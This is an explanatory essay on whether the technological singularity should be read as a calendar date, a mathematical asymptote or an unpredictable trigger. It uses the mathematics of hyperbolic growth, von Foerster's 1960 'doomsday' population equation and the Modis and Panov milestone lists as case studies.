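# Whether the Singularity Is a Date, an Asymptote or an Unpredictable Trigger

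## What a date, an asymptote and a trigger would each mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for ordinary forecasting. In most versions, machines cause this by designing better machines, with each improvement speeding up the next. Some writers give the singularity a calendar date. Others treat it as an asymptote, a limit that an accelerating process approaches, or as a trigger, an event that could come at almost any time and would set off rapid change. A forecast with a date can be checked when that date arrives, but decades without the event would not disprove a forecast that leaves the time unknown.

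The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving regularly. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He described the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning machine intelligence or giving an equation or a date.

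Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of minds greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He later explained the name in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. The mathematical analogy was to a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The analogy from physics was to a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

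### Three schools and nine definitions

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to sort them. His essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) describes three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school, best known through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create more technology. In the strong form, progress follows smooth and usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what a smarter-than-human mind would do once it existed, just as a person would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Yudkowsky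 placed himself in the intelligence-explosion school, alongside the British mathematician I. J. Good. This school holds that minds that surpass human intelligence would use their greater intelligence to improve themselves again. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. That claim describes how the process would run after it started and doesn't predict a date.

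Yudkowsky mainly argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The event-horizon school holds that no one can predict what such minds will do, and the intelligence-explosion school expects progress to depart from the old curve as soon as those minds exist.

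Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, divided the field more finely and found nine meanings in use:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
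- infinite progress in a finite time

Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. The inflexion-point definition says the singularity is when the acceleration ends. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several of the meanings. The introductory site AISafety.info reports that researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims now rarely use the term, partly because its users never agreed on one meaning.

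### The three readings

Definitions this varied are hard to compare, but forecasts built on them make one of three claims about timing, or some mixture of them.

A forecaster who reads the singularity as a date extends a trend until it reaches some level or limit, and names the year. One who reads it as an asymptote describes the shape of a process, in which growth accelerates toward a boundary. One who reads it as a trigger describes an event, such as the first machine better than people at AI research, and the rapid change that would follow, but may have little to say about when the event will come. Vinge wrote that "the precipitating event will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved.

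Yudkowsky's schools only partly match these readings. Accelerating change naturally suggests a date, and the intelligence explosion a trigger. The event-horizon thesis is about what comes after the transition and fits any of the three readings.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Whether an accelerating process has a limit date depends on how it accelerates. A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its current size. The equation is dx/dt = kx, and its solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value and k is the growth rate, so the doubling time is constant. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for CITP, a Princeton technology-policy centre, gives the example of a bank balance that earns 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. The formula gives a finite value for every date, however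 distant, so exponential growth has no limit date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity x. The equation is dx/dt = x²/C, and its solution is x = C/(T − t), where t is the time, T is a fixed later date and C is a constant that sets the scale. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks toward zero, so x passes every finite level before T. T is the limit date, and the vertical line at T on a graph is the asymptote.

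Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. Its equation, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), multiplies the exponential growth rate, kx, by a factor that shrinks as x grows. While x is small, this factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As x nears K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops.

The table below shows one curve of each kind. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50. The exponential doubles every 50 years, the hyperbola is 100/(100 − t), and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

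| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 200 | 16 | no meaningful value | 7.4 |

For the first 50 years these curves would be hard to tell apart from rough data, although the logistic curve has a ceiling and the hyperbola is by then only 50 years from becoming infinite. The hyperbola's doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, in an endless series that adds up to exactly 100 years. Its growth rate is 1% a year at the start, 10% in year 90 and 100% in year 99. After year 100 the formula gives negative numbers, so it can't describe what comes next. The logistic curve grows fastest around year 135, when it reaches half its ceiling, and that midpoint is the "singularity" under Sandberg's inflexion-point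 definition.

Felten doubted that any real process behaves like the middle column. A literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero, and he held that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano has the stronger argument about the long run of history. But past increases in a growth rate don't guarantee further increases, and Christiano himself expected progress to slow eventually.

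Felten was also right that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity at any date. A quantity that squares itself every decade, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, will overtake every exponential but is finite in every year. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of AI progress have neglected this intermediate kind of growth because the equation they usually start from allows nothing between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

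### Two senses of "asymptote"

In the strict sense, an asymptotic singularity has a limit date. People also use "asymptotic" loosely for any curve that keeps rising and looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge of a chart. An exponential on ordinary axes looks like that, but the effect depends on where the chart stops. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes a gentle slope, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead. The writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in 2006 in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, the singularity would have seemed due in 1800.

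Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, not infinity. He still thought some stretches of a smooth curve matter more than others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million changed the world, though it looks identical on a logarithmic chart.

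Kelly's argument works against an exponential but not against a hyperbola, whose limit date is the same from every point on the curve. Kurzweil's reply allows an exponential to have a date, but that date depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. The exponential in the table passes 4 in year 100 and 16 in year 200, and nothing in the curve makes either level more important than the other. Kurzweil's date of 2045, given in LessWrong's summary of the accelerating-change school, depends on such a threshold.

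Even when a model has a true vertical asymptote, modellers typically expect its equations to stop matching reality at some point before the limit date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes anything will become infinite. Sandberg compares the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but do not discredit it elsewhere. A limit date is therefore best read as the latest date by which the growth pattern must break, and the model may still be useful until then. As Ord points out, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time can cover an enormous range of capability. The one in the table takes 90 years to grow tenfold, nine more years to do so again, and less than a year for the next tenfold rise.

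### Predicting when, and predicting what follows

Someone who calls the singularity unpredictable may mean that nobody can tell when it will come, or that nobody can tell what the world will be like afterwards. The futurist David Wood separates the two in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* with the example of a nuclear bomb wired to the random decay of a radioactive atom. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, even though the devastation it will cause is predictable. Kurzweil's position is nearly the reverse, since he gives a fairly definite date but thinks it is hard to foresee what comes after it.

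Wood thinks that neither the timing nor the outcome can be predicted, and he traces this idea to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1873 essay, Maxwell called situations "singular points" when a cause too small to measure has very large effects, such as a spark that kindles a forest or a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. This older sense of the word does not involve a growth curve and is close to the trigger reading.

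A model can also give probabilities for when the singularity will happen instead of an exact date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a standard equation for AI that speeds up its own development, which has a single limit date. They replaced its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, at an average rate that rises with capability. Under the same condition that gives the smooth equation its limit date, the random version is certain to explode, but there is a spread of possible dates. Even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model, the typical error stays the same fraction of the expected wait as the explosion approaches. If it is a quarter of the wait when ten years remain, it is still a quarter when ten days remain. The result is a theorem about a simplified process, and Li and colleagues do not offer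 it as a forecast.

The readings can also combine. A vertical asymptote always implies a date, but a date can also mark a threshold with no asymptote, as Kurzweil's does. A trigger can start growth towards an asymptote. Sandberg describes a 1985 model of this kind by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. It starts when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability and join the research community. Computing power per dollar then doubles faster as that community grows. With an initial doubling time of four years, the formula reaches infinity between four and five years after the start. With a tenth of the spending on AI it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. The model gives no calendar date because it does not predict when the first such machine will arrive.

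The starting event may not be easy to identify either. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He contrasted it with a "soft takeoff" that lasts years, in which people might dispute when it began and ended.

### Shocks from outside a model

An exogenous shock is an outside event, such as a war, a plague, a law or a shortage, that changes the course of what a model describes. Economists call a change endogenous when the model itself generates it. The levelling-off of a logistic curve is endogenous because the equation includes the term that slows growth. The random timing of improvements in Li and colleagues' model is endogenous too. But that model's results do not cover setbacks, so its spread of dates does not account for a war or a ban.

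Whether an event is part of a model or external to it depends on what the modeller included. Rein Taagepera's 1979 population model, which Sandberg also reviews, includes an equation for the depletion of non-renewable resources. If those resources run out in the model, population levels off and then probably declines. The hyperbola x = C/(T − t) has only a constant, C, and a date, T, so a famine or a war can appear only as a departure from the curve.

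## The 1960 population equation that gave a date in November 2026

One of the most famous limit dates, which has now passed, came from population data. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and two of his students fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page article in the journal Science, reported that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The article doesn't discuss intelligent machines, but it is an unusually pure example of an asymptote with a date attached, and we can compare its curve with 66 years of later population data.

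### Why people might multiply faster as they become more numerous

Von Foerster and colleagues began by imagining a paradise with unlimited food and no dangers, where each individual has a fixed birth rate and a fixed death rate. The difference between the two rates, which they called productivity and wrote as a, is also fixed, so the population N grows exponentially according to dN/dt = aN.

Real environments are finite, so biologists usually assume that a decreases as N rises. More animals in the same space compete harder for food, and predators find them more easily. If a decreases linearly with N, the population follows the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

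Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought humans were different because humans communicate. Among creatures that cannot coordinate, one individual's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can talk form coalitions, and when a coalition includes everyone, the population is in effect a single player in a two-player game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it can reduce more hazards and raise living conditions above what nature provides. The growth rate per person, a, should therefore rise with the population, N. The three supported this with one sentence citing the long build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the recent spread of mass communication. Retellings often turn the idea into a theory of invention, in which each extra person might make a discovery, but the 1960 model has no separate term for technology.

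### From the assumption to the limit date

The model makes productivity rise as a power of population, a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Putting that into the growth equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The next step is to collect the terms in N on one side:

N^(−1 − 1/k) dN = a₀ dt.

Integrating from the present time t to the date T at which N becomes infinite gives kN^(−1/k) on the left and a₀(T − t) on the right. Solving for N then gives

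N = K/(T − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

When k is 1, the equation is the hyperbola C/(T − t). The growth rate is k/(T − t), so it depends only on how much time is left until T. For k close to 1, the doubling time is about half the time left.

Any positive value of k gives a finite T. The infinity therefore comes from the assumption that larger populations grow faster in this particular way, and the data determine only the date.

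### The fit, and how far the date was a joke

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to copy one another. They used world totals because migration and local ups and downs partly cancel out. A note adds that they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave these values:

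- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population.

The calculation gave the year, but the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value does fall in the middle of that month, but its error of 5.5 years either way covers every day from about May 2021 to May 2032.

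It is harder to say how seriously von Foerster took the rest. Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. He says von Foerster wanted to show that a model whose rules never change is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to push people to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it. The historian Alan MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that the authors had first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed the word to "squeezed". MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character when he answered his critics.

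According to the article's subtitle, population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. Growth did not continue that way, so this conditional prediction never failed. But the text also includes the line "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", with no condition attached.

### Sixty-six years of results

The table compares the fitted formula's population figures with rounded United Nations estimates. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires in each year.

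| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

The Mexican magazine Selecciones (2026) used UN data to report in February that the world's population had passed 8.3 billion. It is now growing by less than 1% a year.

The formula underestimated world population for decades. Stuart Umpleby, who collected the follow-up literature in *Papers on World Population*, published a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the turning point at around 1993.

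Three decades of good forecasts support the hyperbola less than they seem to, because a hyperbola and an exponential are nearly the same over so short a period. An exponential that starts at 3 billion in 1960 and grows by 1.9% a year also gives the right figure for 1993, about 5.6 billion.

The growth rate is the better test, and by that measure the formula went wrong much earlier. In the 1960s the population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the formula predicted. The actual rate then fell while the formula's rate kept climbing, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. By 1993 the formula's rate was 2.9% a year and the actual rate was about 1.5%. The extra growth of the 1960s and early 1970s kept this divergence from showing in the population total for almost twenty years.

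### Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon

As a test of predictability, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had known the equation and had the population evidence available at the time. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. The article mentions "simple calculations" behind these figures but does not print them.

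The claim, if right, suggests that the data follow a hyperbola. A hyperbola's limit date is fixed, so estimates made from longer records should come closer to it, and von Foerster and colleagues reported that pattern. But the error shrank much less as a share of the time remaining. It was roughly a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and von Foerster's group.

The exercise proves very little about forecasting. The three monarchs' forecasts are compared with the 1960 estimate of T, since there was no actual doomsday to check them against. The monarchs are also given the form of the equation, which was chosen after looking at all the data up to the 1950s. The exercise therefore measures whether the older and newer estimates fit a single curve. Agreement among the four forecasts doesn't show that they are correct, and all four were wrong.

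"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also reassures readers that it extends the evidence only 4% beyond the last data point. That is true in years, but nearly all of the population growth on the curve lies beyond the data. The curve doubles only about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, then infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

The early part of the record is also shaky. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas later estimates mostly run from about 170 million to 300 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,000 years, and that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. If so, population was not yet growing hyperbolically in Charlemagne's time, and he would have had no good reason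 to expect a date in the 2020s.

The date also depends on the data and the exponent. Yakovenko's hyperbola has its limit in 2030. *Hominid evolution* (2010) matches the figures up to 2000 with a limit date near 2040. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, gets a reasonable fit with a date of 2100 by raising k to 1.17. The published error of 5.5 years doesn't include the much larger risk that the hyperbola is the wrong curve.

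The same method can also produce a date for world economic output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output from year 1 to 1973 followed a steeper hyperbola than population did, and would have reached infinity on Saturday, 23 July 2005. David Roodman's later model of world output adds random shocks to this kind of growth, so it gives a range of dates.

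### What ended the trend

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and then birth rates fell. That decline, not war, plague or famine, ended the hyperbolic growth. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the global birth rate today at roughly half its 1960 level. In Gibbs's article, Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

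An ordinary catastrophe would only have delayed the equation's date. If a disaster had killed a tenth of humanity in 1960 and changed nothing else, the smaller population would have grown more slowly for a while, and T would have come seven or eight years later. The curve would still have risen to infinity. Famine did kill tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961, and world population still exceeded the formula's predictions for the next three decades.

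Falling birth rates broke the link between a larger population and faster growth. In a narrow sense this came from outside the model, since the equation combines births and deaths into one growth rate that can only rise as N rises. But the people who had fewer children were the people the model describes, living in the growing cities and reached by the mass media that the authors had given as reasons for faster growth. It makes more sense to call this a feedback missing from the model than an exogenous shock. A society that can organise to lower its death rate can also lower its birth rate, but the equation included only the fall in deaths.

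In the last part of their article, headed "Population Servo", von Foerster and colleagues wrote that people need not wait for nature to check their numbers, because they can control their own fertility. They imagined a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature. For the population to stay constant, births must equal deaths, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed proposals such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and did not say which they preferred.

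The halving has now happened, although it took decades. Population is still growing because death rates fell too, and the large generations born earlier had children of their own. Some governments tried to run something like a peoplo-stat, most famously China with its one-child policy. But birth rates also fell steeply in countries that never forced anyone to have fewer children, so a central controller can't be the main explanation.

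A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, predicted what happened better than the equation did. She read about the article in Time magazine and wrote to von Foerster in November 1960. In the letter, which MacEachern found in the archive, she said that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

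*End of the world in 2026?* gives another explanation, that the model lacks a limit on resources. The missing limit would matter eventually, but this explanation doesn't fit the history well, because birth rates fell furthest in rich countries, where food was most plentiful.

Biology would have stopped the curve soon afterwards in any case. The formula requires growth of 4% a year by about 2002, which few countries have ever kept up through births alone, and 10% by 2017. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, deriving the hyperbola as an approximation to a fuller growth equation. The approximation is valid only while the feedback from population to growth is weak, and it fails as that feedback becomes strong near the limit date.

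*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) projects that world population will peak in 2030 instead of reaching a singularity. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the 2080s. They are probably the better guide because the UN builds them from births and deaths in each country.

### Whether the singularity was "cancelled" around 1960

The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the end of this trend also cancelled a technological singularity. For most of history, he found, the time the world economy took to double kept shrinking, along a line that pointed to infinite growth in the early 21st century. He suggested that an economist in ancient Egypt or medieval Burgundy could have drawn the line and got about the same result. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking.

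Alexander's explanation is a loop in which more people come up with more inventions, inventions produce more food and other goods, and those goods support more people. The loop held as long as extra wealth led to extra children. When families in richer societies began to have fewer children than they could afford, wealth no longer produced a matching supply of new inventors. Machines made up for some of the missing labour, but they couldn't invent anything, so growth continued at a steady rate instead of a rising one.

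Alexander called much of this very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano. The loop is a plausible reason for the slowdown, and it explains why population and output left their curves within a few decades of each other. But 1960 is too exact, because population growth was still speeding up after that and the number of people fell behind the formula only in the 1990s. Alexander's imaginary Egyptian has the same problem as Charlemagne, since modern reconstructions of ancient economies are rough and the curve was chosen later.

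The number of researchers doesn't have to follow the number of people, either. Alexander noted that a growing share of the population went into research after 1960, which offset part of the slowdown, although he thought discoveries were also getting harder to make. A shrinking population could later slow research. He also left open the possibility that the singularity could return if money can buy AI systems that do research, because wealth would again produce inventors and the loop could restart without a rise in births. "Cancelled" therefore applies to the singularity driven by human population, and the argument gives no date for one driven by machines.

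### The same curve fitted to AI

In early 2026 an essay called *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* applied von Foerster's kind of curve to AI, also half as a joke. Its author fitted a hyperbola to five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot
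- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

The author first looked for one limit date that would fit all five measures. The best date was always the latest the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant limit is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. The author then tested each measure separately to see whether some finite date fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. A straight line fitted the other four measures better.

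The essay concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement is a fair reading of one data series, but the claim about constant improvement goes too far. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten however capable the models become, and the Copilot series has only two data points. The author also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures, which means those figures grow exponentially.

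## Historical milestones whose intervals shrink towards 2027 or 2029

Von Foerster fitted his hyperbola to world population, which people can at least try to count. Other writers later found nearly the same curve, with nearly the same limit date, in lists of the great turning points of life and civilisation. The intervals between these milestones keep getting shorter, and if they continue to shrink in the same proportion, infinitely many milestones will fit before a fixed date. This is the purest version of the singularity as an asymptote, because the date comes only from the spacing of events.

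### Two lists of turning points

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, compiled one of the lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He collected 302 dates from 13 sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a Nobel-winning biochemist, and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil charted them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, so the list usually carries both men's names.

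The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made the other list at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. It has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

The table shows the time from some of these turning points to the next entry on the same list. Where Panov gave a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint.

| Turning point | Wait on the Modis–Kurzweil list (years) | Wait on Panov's list (years) |
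|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 220 million | 315 million |
| First members of the human line | 2.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Farming | 6,100 | 5,000 |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 314 | 335 |
| Steam-powered industry | 125 | 115 |
| Modern physics, cars and radio | 50 | not listed |
| Mid-20th century (nuclear energy, DNA, the information economy) | 45 | 41 |

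### How shrinking intervals produce a date

Suppose milestones come 90 years apart, then 30, then 10, with each interval a third of the one before. If the first falls in year 0, the next ones fall in years 90, 120, 130 and 133⅓. The intervals add up to 90/(1 − 1/3) = 135 years, so infinitely many milestones fall before year 135 and none after it.

The rate of milestones in the same series follows a hyperbola. Each interval takes up two-thirds of the time left when it begins: 90 years out of 135, then 30 out of 45, then 10 out of 15. The number of milestones per year is one divided by the interval, or 1.5/(135 − t), where t is the number of years since the series began.

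Kurzweil's charts showed the time to the next event. Panov turned that upside down and plotted events per year, which makes the hyperbola easier to see. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a reanalysis that first appeared in 2018, did the same for both lists and looked for the limit date that gave the closest fit. With t as the calendar year, the rates are:

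- Modis–Kurzweil list: 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − t)

In both formulas, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left before the limit. The wait is about a thousand years when the limit is two thousand years away, and about a century around 1829, when the limit is two hundred years away.

Kurzweil called this acceleration exponential. Korotayev found that an exponential accounts for only 28% of the variation in the Modis–Kurzweil rates, compared with 99.9% for a hyperbola. Because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time, the list has a limit date, which Kurzweil apparently didn't notice. He based his own date of 2045 on trends in computing.

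The formulas are already hard to reconcile with recent history. After the internet, which Modis dated to 1995, the first formula puts the next milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024. The second implies nearly two milestones a year by the start of 2026. Someone could find candidates, many of them in AI, but would struggle to argue that each was as important as farming or the printing press.

### What the limit date might mean

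Taken literally, the formulas imply that the rate of change becomes infinite. The historian Akop Nazaretyan came closest to this reading when he wrote, in a passage Korotayev quotes, that the curve turns vertical around the middle of the 21st century, as the speed of evolution tends to infinity and the gaps between transitions vanish. But he didn't think history would stop there. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan called the point a "polyfurcation", a fork with several branches, and considered what civilisation might do beyond it. Korotayev objected that the mathematics doesn't point to mid-century, since Panov's calculation had given 2004.

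The limit can also be read as the point where the old pattern breaks, after which the new pattern could be faster or slower. Some writers in Big History, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as a single story, expect a transition as large as the invention of farming.

Korotayev expects a slowdown, and thinks it began decades before the limit date. His main argument is that world population followed the same kind of equation, with almost the same limit date, and left the curve in the early 1970s. He admits that the close match between the dates is largely a coincidence. Panov also studied a slowdown in science and technology soon after he found his limit of 2004.

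The population curve is a good reason not to take the infinity literally. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown in invention, because the milestone formulas don't include one. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) also point out in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that the two curves describe different things. The number of people follows a hyperbola in von Foerster's equation, but on the milestone lists only the rate of new milestones does, and their running total grows much more slowly, as a logarithm.

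### Modis's bell curve

Modis never accepted the limit date that others drew from his list. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He treated all the milestones as equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the wait that follows. A milestone followed by a 10-year wait adds nine times as much complexity as one followed by a 90-year wait.

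Modis plotted these values against each milestone's number on the list instead of its date. On that scale, an exponential produces the same 90, 30, 10 series and leads to a limit date. He compared the exponential with the bell-shaped curve of a logistic's growth rate, which looks exponential at first, then peaks and falls. If milestones follow the bell curve, they eventually start to spread out again.

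The 2002 data barely distinguished the two curves. Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. In a later update, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he noted that both curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. The choice between endless acceleration and long decline therefore depended mostly on a single interval. Modis also argued against the exponential on common-sense grounds, because it would have put all future milestones within less than 26 years. But common sense could equally have counted against the logistic, which led him to conclude that the universe is about halfway through its life.

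The update added an argument from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder rises the whole time, but the mixture is hardest to describe partway through, when it is full of swirls. Modis thinks the complexity of the human world will peak and fall in the same way. Even if the analogy holds, it can't show where the world is now relative to that peak.

His logistic forecasts for the next three milestones have changed over time:

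| Paper | Next | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | 2038 | 2083 | 2152 |
| Modis, 2024 | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |
| Modis, 2025 | 2050–2052 | 2085–2092 | 2142–2163 |

The 2024 paper also listed the exponential's forecast dates for five milestones: 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis reported that none of them had appeared. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a level with the internet. That was ten years before the logistic's forecast date and 14 years after the exponential's first. The logistic was somewhat closer, but Modis also chose the milestone and its date.

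With AI included, the last three intervals on his revised list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so they were still shrinking in 2023. He expects the next interval to be about as long as the last and later ones to be longer. Another equally important turning point in the 2030s would be strong evidence against his curve.

The peak has moved too. In 2002 Modis put it around 1990, just before the internet. The fit in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) puts it between the internet and AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but by 2026 he expected it to add more. His method can't yet show which is right, because it measures a milestone by the time until the next one.

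### Who chooses the milestones

Recent history may seem to contain more milestones partly because people know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and haven't yet had time to forget the recent events that turn out not to matter. A list-maker can easily count radio and the transistor as separate turning points while giving a billion years of microbial life a single entry.

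Modis drew up his first list of milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics later said that the choice could be biased, and Modis shared the worry, so he looked for independent lists. Of the 12 he found, only Sagan's covered the 20th century, and Modis thought Sagan had picked events to fill the slots in his calendar. He therefore added a list of his own. For the 2025 paper he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the four main lists behind the result were Sagan's, one from the biochemist Paul Boyer, one that Modis had helped to write, and one that ChatGPT produced and Modis edited.

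The way Modis combined the lists raises a more serious problem. He sorted the 302 dates into time bins that widen by a constant factor going back into the past, and chose the widths so that each bin caught one cluster. He said the clusters suggested the bins. But if each bin is three times as wide as the one after it and each contains one milestone, the milestones will tend to be spaced like the 90, 30, 10 series and will converge near the date from which the list-maker counted back.

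Korotayev also had doubts about the choice of milestones. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov had no sources in common and still produced almost the same equation. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, for example, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. But we would also expect similar equations if the curve came from the way people make such lists. Both men were looking back from about the year 2000, and using different sources doesn't correct for that.

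The 99.9% fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the intervals range from billions of years down to 45 years, and a formula can miss some of them badly and still score almost perfectly. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, for example, the interval from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens* is about 50% longer than the formula gives.

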